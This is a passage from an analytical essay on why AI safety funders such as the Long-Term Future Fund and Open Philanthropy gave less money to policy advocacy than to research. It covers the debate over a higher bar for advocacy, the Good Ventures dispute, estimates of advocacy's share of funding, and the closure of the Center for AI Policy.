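| Few people apply, and the bar is the same as for research | 20 | 30% | 6 |
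| More people apply, and the bar is higher | 60 | 10% | 6 |
| More people apply, and the bar is the same, but their proposals are weaker | 60 | 10% | 6 |

Acceptance rates for each type of work would distinguish the first explanation from the other two. The fund gave only an overall rate for late 2021, which was 54% excluding applications it rejected without a full evaluation. But even rates by type of work would not show whether policy applicants faced a higher bar or submitted weaker proposals, which is what Bergal and Hilton disagreed about. That would require acceptance rates for policy and research applicants of similar quality.

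To measure quality, someone would have to rate each proposal's likely benefit and the applicant's ability separately from its risks, ideally without knowing the fund's decision. The managers' final scores would not be a good measure, because a manager who feared harm from a policy project would already have lowered its score. Another test would compare the outcomes of grants that only just passed. If the bar for policy was higher, the weakest funded policy projects should have turned out better on average than the weakest funded research projects, though people might not agree on how to measure success.

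In 2024 a reader asked why the fund's list contained so little policy, governance and advocacy work. A manager answered that the fund didn't receive many such applications. Many good policy organisations already existed, the manager said, and junior people were often better off joining one than working alone or starting their own. The manager added that the effective altruism label made some policy grants awkward to publicise, and that others looked like general support for the field. The manager also said that the fund's managers were very excited about policy work and often tried to pass along applications they couldn't fund.

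That is the first explanation in the table, and it may have been true by 2024, when Bergal had left and there were more policy organisations to join. It doesn't explain the rejections Hilton described in 2022. The manager also didn't mention a higher bar. The fund may also have partly caused the shortage of applicants, since Bergal had described her higher bar in public.

### The closure and the successor funds

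Parikh, who led the LTFF at the end, gave several reasons for closing it in 2026. Other funders had moved into AI safety, he and his colleagues had other work they thought would do more good, and friction with CEA, the host charity, had narrowed the grants he would consider. According to EA Funds, the risks to CEA were reputational as well as legal. Parikh thought CEA's caution was reasonable and said most of the fund's grants had caused no difficulty.

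Policy grants might also be scarce because of this friction. A manager who expects a grant to take weeks of legal work may drop it without deciding that it would do harm.

CEA also houses the successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Its two main subjects are AI governance and technical safety, and it accepts applications from individuals, new organisations and existing organisations with new projects. Grants will typically be below $150,000. The fund can still make the kinds of grant that caused friction, and CEA is trying to simplify the process for them. EA Funds promises quarterly reports that include confidential grants in the totals and break spending down by subject. These would show how much goes to governance, but not how many governance applicants the fund rejects.

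Most of the LTFF's remaining money, about $2.8 million, was to go to existing applicants or be distributed through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka launched in 2026 to help donors fund projects together. The platform takes applications from individuals, companies and non-US groups, and from 501(c)(4) organisations, which may lobby without limit. Donors choose whose recommendations to follow and can set their own restrictions. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million.

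No donor or evaluator on the platform can block another's grant, although Habryka may refuse to process a payment through the platform's legal entities. An advocacy group therefore needs to convince only one donor, and an anonymous adviser can't stop the grant. This removes the veto that Hilton's applicants complained about, but leaves the platform more exposed to the unilateralist's curse.

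## Open Philanthropy, advocacy groups and the charge of excessive caution

Open Philanthropy stated its higher bar in writing, which the LTFF's managers never did in their grant reports. In early 2025 it declined to support the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group led by Jason Green-Lowe. An Open Philanthropy employee wrote to him that CAIP did not clear "our especially high bar for recommending 501(c)(4) advocacy organizations". The employee explained that donors' money for such groups was scarce because the work was more sensitive and the tax treatment was worse.

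Unlike Bergal's bar, which applied to contact with officials, that bar applied to a legal form. The employee praised some of CAIP's work, such as developing detailed policies and educating policymakers, and pointed out that an ordinary charity could do it.

### Uncertainty, fit and quality

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy gave a more general explanation on the EA Forum around the end of 2024. He said that he and his colleagues were unsure how large the risks from AI were, which were worst, when they might arrive and what would reduce them. Most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding had therefore gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge, such as research by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and less had gone to advocacy for specific interventions.

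Bergal had worried mostly about harm and weak proposals. Muehlhauser's reason was that a funder who doesn't know which policy is right should pay for people and knowledge that will be useful whatever the answer is. In 2021 he saw no consensus even on whether speeding up AI was good or bad, but by 2023 he was less uncertain and tentatively favoured some policies.

Green-Lowe thought that by 2025 even a tentative view was too cautious, because American developers faced almost no binding safety rules and some regulation was clearly better than none. He calculated that a law with a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths would be worth $1 trillion if each life was worth $1 million. He put the industry's cost of complying with CAIP's proposals at about $1 billion a year. But the calculation leaves out possible harm from the law. If the law also had a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster of the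 same size, perhaps by entrenching a bad regulator, the expected benefit would disappear. A grant to an advocacy group also only slightly changes the odds that a law passes.

Muehlhauser also warned applicants not to read too much into a refusal. His team often thought a project was good but better suited to another funder, or had other priorities that quarter. For example, a policy group outside the US might do better with local donors, and some groups might not want money from a funder with ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy advised more than 20 donors besides Good Ventures and had helped direct tens of millions of dollars from them in a year. But these donors turned down most of its recommendations, so a project that didn't suit Good Ventures could easily go unfunded.

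Trevor Levin, who had recently joined Open Philanthropy, described in more detail in late 2023 what he looked for in advocacy. He was writing in a personal capacity, replying to a critic who complained that people could see which advocacy groups Open Philanthropy did not fund but not why. Levin agreed that it had published less of its thinking than would be ideal, and said an increasingly hostile environment made openness risky for its partners. He liked more advocacy projects than he thought it should fund. He named two it had supported, by the think tank Institute for Progress and the economist Sam Hammond, who both had strong records of explaining policy to the right people.

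Above all, Levin wanted advocates to stick to what they were good at, especially where a failure could make other people's work harder. He would be excited to see someone with long experience of Congress meet its staff, or a veteran of animal welfare campaigns try similar methods on AI. He was very nervous about quick victories won with bad arguments. He thought activists who called for a pause in AI development sometimes overstated their claims, and that the demand might put off the experts policymakers rely on.

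Levin gave one example in favour of louder groups. In Europe, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter calling for a pause, which caused some controversy. Levin thought the letter had also started a public conversation that made The Future Society's quieter policy discussions more productive. A funder who judges each group separately could count the controversy against the louder group but miss some of the benefit, because it went to another group.

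Levin also said that Open Philanthropy was fairly optimistic about advocacy and communications but had needed time to hire people who could judge them. Some of the delay therefore came from a lack of staff rather than fear of harm.

One critic wrote that Open Philanthropy had tried to block or restrain several efforts to explain AI risk to policymakers, on the grounds that the messengers were too inexperienced. That would be much more serious than declining to fund them, but the critic named no cases and added that the blocking had become less severe and that some of it might have prevented harm.

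In 2025 Muehlhauser encouraged people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone to say so loudly and repeatedly, because he considered the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. He still thought that most concrete progress, such as export controls on chips and the companies' safety policies, had come from dozens of people working mostly behind the scenes. One commenter replied that this quiet work had probably done more harm than good. The commenter argued that the export controls had contributed to an arms race with China, and that President Biden's executive order had made AI risk more partisan by mixing extinction with short-term issues. The commenter wasn't confident in these claims, but if they are even partly right, favoring discreet insiders over public campaigners doesn't remove the risk of doing harm.

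### The dispute over Good Ventures

Open Philanthropy's staff could recommend only what donors would accept. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and by default stopped expanding into new causes. Open Philanthropy announced that it would set a higher bar for any grant that drew on the foundation's limited attention. In the ensuing discussion, Dustin Moskovitz said that grants placed burdens on him beyond the money. For example, he worried about retribution for his and his wife's work in national politics, but accepted that worry because he believed in the work. Where he was less convinced, he preferred to let another donor take over.

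Oliver Habryka thought that this had distorted the whole field. In *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, a 2025 podcast episode hosted by Elizabeth Van Nostrand and a colleague, he argued that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, Habryka said, a project's reputational risk had to be obviously low, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts described the episode as pretty one-sided, and Habryka had a stake in the matter because his own organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, had lost Open Philanthropy's support.

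If he was right, some advocacy groups faced a bar that had little to do with their effect on AI risk, since a grant can embarrass a donor without harming the world. An adviser who worked in government relations commented under Green-Lowe's appeal for donations that opponents had deliberately tied AI safety groups to their funders in the press, which increased the risk to any prominent donor who supported federal policy work.

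Habryka's most specific claim was that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center". He thought this would push AI policy groups to avoid Republicans for fear of losing their funding. Others pointed to Open Philanthropy's past grants to the Niskanen Center for immigration policy and to an arm of the American Conservative Union for criminal justice reform. Those grants were unrelated to AI, and the criminal justice grant dated from 2021, before the change Habryka described. Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours wrote in January 2025 that many think tanks on the Republican side had lately lost Open Philanthropy's support. One he named was the Foundation for American Innovation, where Hammond worked.

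Muehlhauser conceded that Good Ventures had told his team it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. But he said the limits were fuzzy and much narrower than Habryka claimed, and that many of the foundation's grantees regularly worked with Republicans. His team also recommended right-of-centre projects to other donors. He denied that money was the bottleneck, saying that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for such work, but that after years of searching his team had found only a few projects above its bar.

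Habryka didn't believe this. He thought Open Philanthropy rarely met the people who could do such work well, partly because of its own earlier choices. Muehlhauser's evidence can't settle the matter, because a funder with too high a bar would also find few projects that cleared it.

On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was now open to a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case. Open Philanthropy didn't consider this a huge change, since it already worked with other donors. But the change suggests that Good Ventures had previously turned some of this work away.

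### Counting advocates and money

Critics have tried to measure how little advocacy the field pays for. In *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), a series of seven posts, Green-Lowe estimated that there were three AI governance researchers for every advocate. He used US organisations' websites and some LinkedIn profiles to classify people, mainly by job title. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6. He left out technical researchers, staff at British organisations and CAIP's ten employees, who were about to lose their jobs. If all ten counted as advocates, the ratio would fall to about 3.1.

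Green-Lowe didn't publish his list because many of the organisations prefer to keep a low profile, but he offered to show it privately to people with good reasons to see it. Job titles are also only a rough guide to who does advocacy, since some researchers brief officials. To allow for this, he assumed that every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy, at half the effectiveness of a professional, and still got a ratio of almost three.

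He thought the ratio should be reversed. In his view, AI policy research changes nothing until someone turns it into a bill and persuades politicians to pass it. Researchers make advocates more effective, so their value depends on how many advocates there are. If each researcher made every advocate 1% more effective, then with 56 advocates and 200 researchers, one more researcher would add about as much as half an unaided advocate. One more advocate would add as much as three, because they could draw on all that research.

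The argument works well if the field already knows what to ask for. But if advocates are pushing a harmful policy, the same multiplication triples the damage. Green-Lowe and Muehlhauser therefore disagreed mainly about whether the research had gone far enough. Green-Lowe listed eleven policy ideas that researchers had proposed, often years earlier, but nobody had drafted in detail or taken to politicians. If those ideas are good, more papers are a poor use of the next dollar. Some research also serves people other than today's advocates, such as officials who have to write rules quickly after an accident.

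In September 2025 Tristan Williams, a former research fellow at CAIP, estimated that less than 3% of AI safety funding went to advocacy. He put the share at under 2% from a rough look at published grants, counting only direct advocacy of the kind that 501(c)(4) groups do. After allowing for private grants and individual donors, he was 90% confident that the true share was between 1% and 15%. Someone who knew the field's finances suggested 2.5% as a best guess. On Williams's estimate of $800 million in total annual spending, 2.5% would be $20 million.

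This is compatible with Green-Lowe's count, in which more than a fifth of the staff were advocates, because Williams compared advocacy with all AI safety spending, including technical research. But his estimate is very loose. He thought total spending could be between $400 million and $2 billion, so his ranges allow for between $4 million and $300 million of advocacy.

In 2026, a writer on the EA Forum attempted a third count by searching for the word "policy" in Coefficient Giving's list of 158 grants for 2025, and found only three for policy work. A commenter named five more among the grants above $1 million alone, including one to the Centre for the Governance of AI and one to the Center for a New American Security. The writer admitted that the method was not very robust.

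The writer was mainly interested in groups that can lobby without limit, and the correction didn't affect that point because the writer believed all five were 501(c)(3) charities. The only notable grant to a 501(c)(4) that the writer found was $3 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a bipartisan group in Washington, in August 2024. So Open Philanthropy's bar did not exclude all lobbying groups. The writer also compared the $310,000 that the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm spent on lobbying in 2025 with more than $105 million spent by 11 large technology companies. That comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because technology companies also lobby on tax, privacy and competition, but even a small fraction of their spending would far exceed $310,000.

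These figures don't prove that the bar was too high. Advocacy may receive a small share because few capable people apply, or because US tax law discourages gifts to lobbying groups. Advocacy also costs less than technical research, some of which needs expensive computing. CAIP's budget for ten people was about $1.6 million a year, so $20 million would pay for about 12 such groups. Whether a thirteenth would do more good than another research project depends on how good the best rejected group is, which can't be inferred from advocacy's average share of funding.

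Green-Lowe suspected that the imbalance arose because researchers feel more comfortable funding other researchers, though he acknowledged that he couldn't read grantmakers' minds. He looked up the backgrounds of grantmakers at five funders, including Open Philanthropy and the LTFF, and counted the equivalent of 19 researchers and five political experts, giving partial credit for mixed experience. This pattern fits his explanation, but it would also appear if funders had decided on good grounds to support research and then hired people who could judge it. Open Philanthropy hired an experienced political specialist in April 2025, shortly after it rejected CAIP.

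### The Center for AI Policy

CAIP began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. It wanted Congress to require private audits of the most advanced AI systems, with a small government office that could block a system's release if an audit was inadequate. According to Green-Lowe, it held 406 meetings with congressional staff in under two years, organised 20 events and persuaded three offices to accept its edits to draft bills. Some of the edits would have given a safety office more power or protected its officials' financial independence.

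None of the three bills passed, which Green-Lowe blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress. He kept the offices' names confidential, as is customary in Washington, so outsiders can't judge how much the edits mattered. The number of meetings mainly measures effort. Green-Lowe acknowledged that even unwelcome groups can usually get a meeting or two with junior staff, but he said CAIP had repeated meetings with senior staff, who also asked for its advice. Williams wrote that "we don't really know" whether the work had an impact.

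CAIP raised money easily in 2024. Several donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour call, and Levin had recently written that CAIP was doing good work and learning quickly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaking programme backed largely by Jaan Tallinn, supported CAIP more than once. In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half. Green-Lowe listed eight funders and individuals who had turned it down, including Open Philanthropy, the LTFF and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors.

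The eight refusals were probably not independent judgments. Some of the funders told Green-Lowe they had heard from third parties that CAIP wasn't a good use of money. One adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted to relying mainly on what people in Washington said. A few poor opinions may therefore have led several funders to refuse CAIP.

Green-Lowe complained that none of the eight could give him a specific criticism. Open Philanthropy's letter did contain specific criticisms, although without examples. The employee doubted CAIP's political skill and thought its lobbying record was better than Open Philanthropy had first believed but still not strong enough. The employee also said the field now had several organisations doing great work and too few donors to fund them all. Another adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund likewise said there were more excellent US policy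 groups than the available money could support. CAIP was therefore losing funding partly to other advocacy groups, which a general bias against advocacy wouldn't explain.

Williams, who gave the frankest account of the group's failings, said CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about how to pursue its mission, and two founding members left early. Several people who knew the funders told him that these problems mattered more than any general opposition to advocacy, and this partly changed his mind. Green-Lowe described the same period more kindly, as one of turnover and overwork in which he did at least three jobs at once. But he too said he had no formal leadership experience before he took over.

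Williams accepted that advocacy deserved a higher bar than research, because it can entrench a bad policy or make an issue partisan, but he still thought funders had set the bar too high. Like Moss, he wanted them to weigh the risk of doing nothing, since AI was becoming a political issue with or without the field's advocates. In response to the fear that one group takes up the space that others need, he cited Representative Bill Foster, who went to other AI safety events after attending a CAIP event where students demonstrated AI risks. Foster is only one friendly politician, though, and may have been interested already. Williams added that nobody he consulted had argued that CAIP did more harm than good.

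If they were right, downside risk alone can't explain why funders let CAIP close. It failed because the funders expected too little benefit from it, or less than from its rivals. A research group with similar staffing problems might have lost its funding too. Open Philanthropy's letter shows that CAIP faced a higher bar than a charity would have, but not whether it would have met the ordinary one.

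Green-Lowe wanted funders to make such comparisons possible by publishing scoring rules. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, in which applicants earned points for measurable results and everyone could see the scores. Open Philanthropy did publish criteria for AI governance grants, such as track record, strategic judgment, awareness of risks and cost-effectiveness, but it weighed them as a whole. Green-Lowe asked how many meetings or edited bills would have justified the roughly $2 million that CAIP cost, and got no answer. One grantmaker told him that targets would tempt groups to hold pointless meetings. Green-Lowe replied that funders could also score the quality of meetings, and could overrule the total score if they explained why.

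Commenters suggested a conflict of interest, since some large funders had invested in AI companies or were close to people who had. Tallinn does not fit this explanation well, because he was an early investor in Anthropic but still funded CAIP and other groups that want to slow AI down.

CAIP ran out of money and stopped operating in mid-2025. Williams knew of no other advocacy group still drafting laws strong enough to reduce the risk substantially. He also thought the field needed an organisation to train advocates, and reported that Open Philanthropy seemed open to applications from anyone who wanted to start one.
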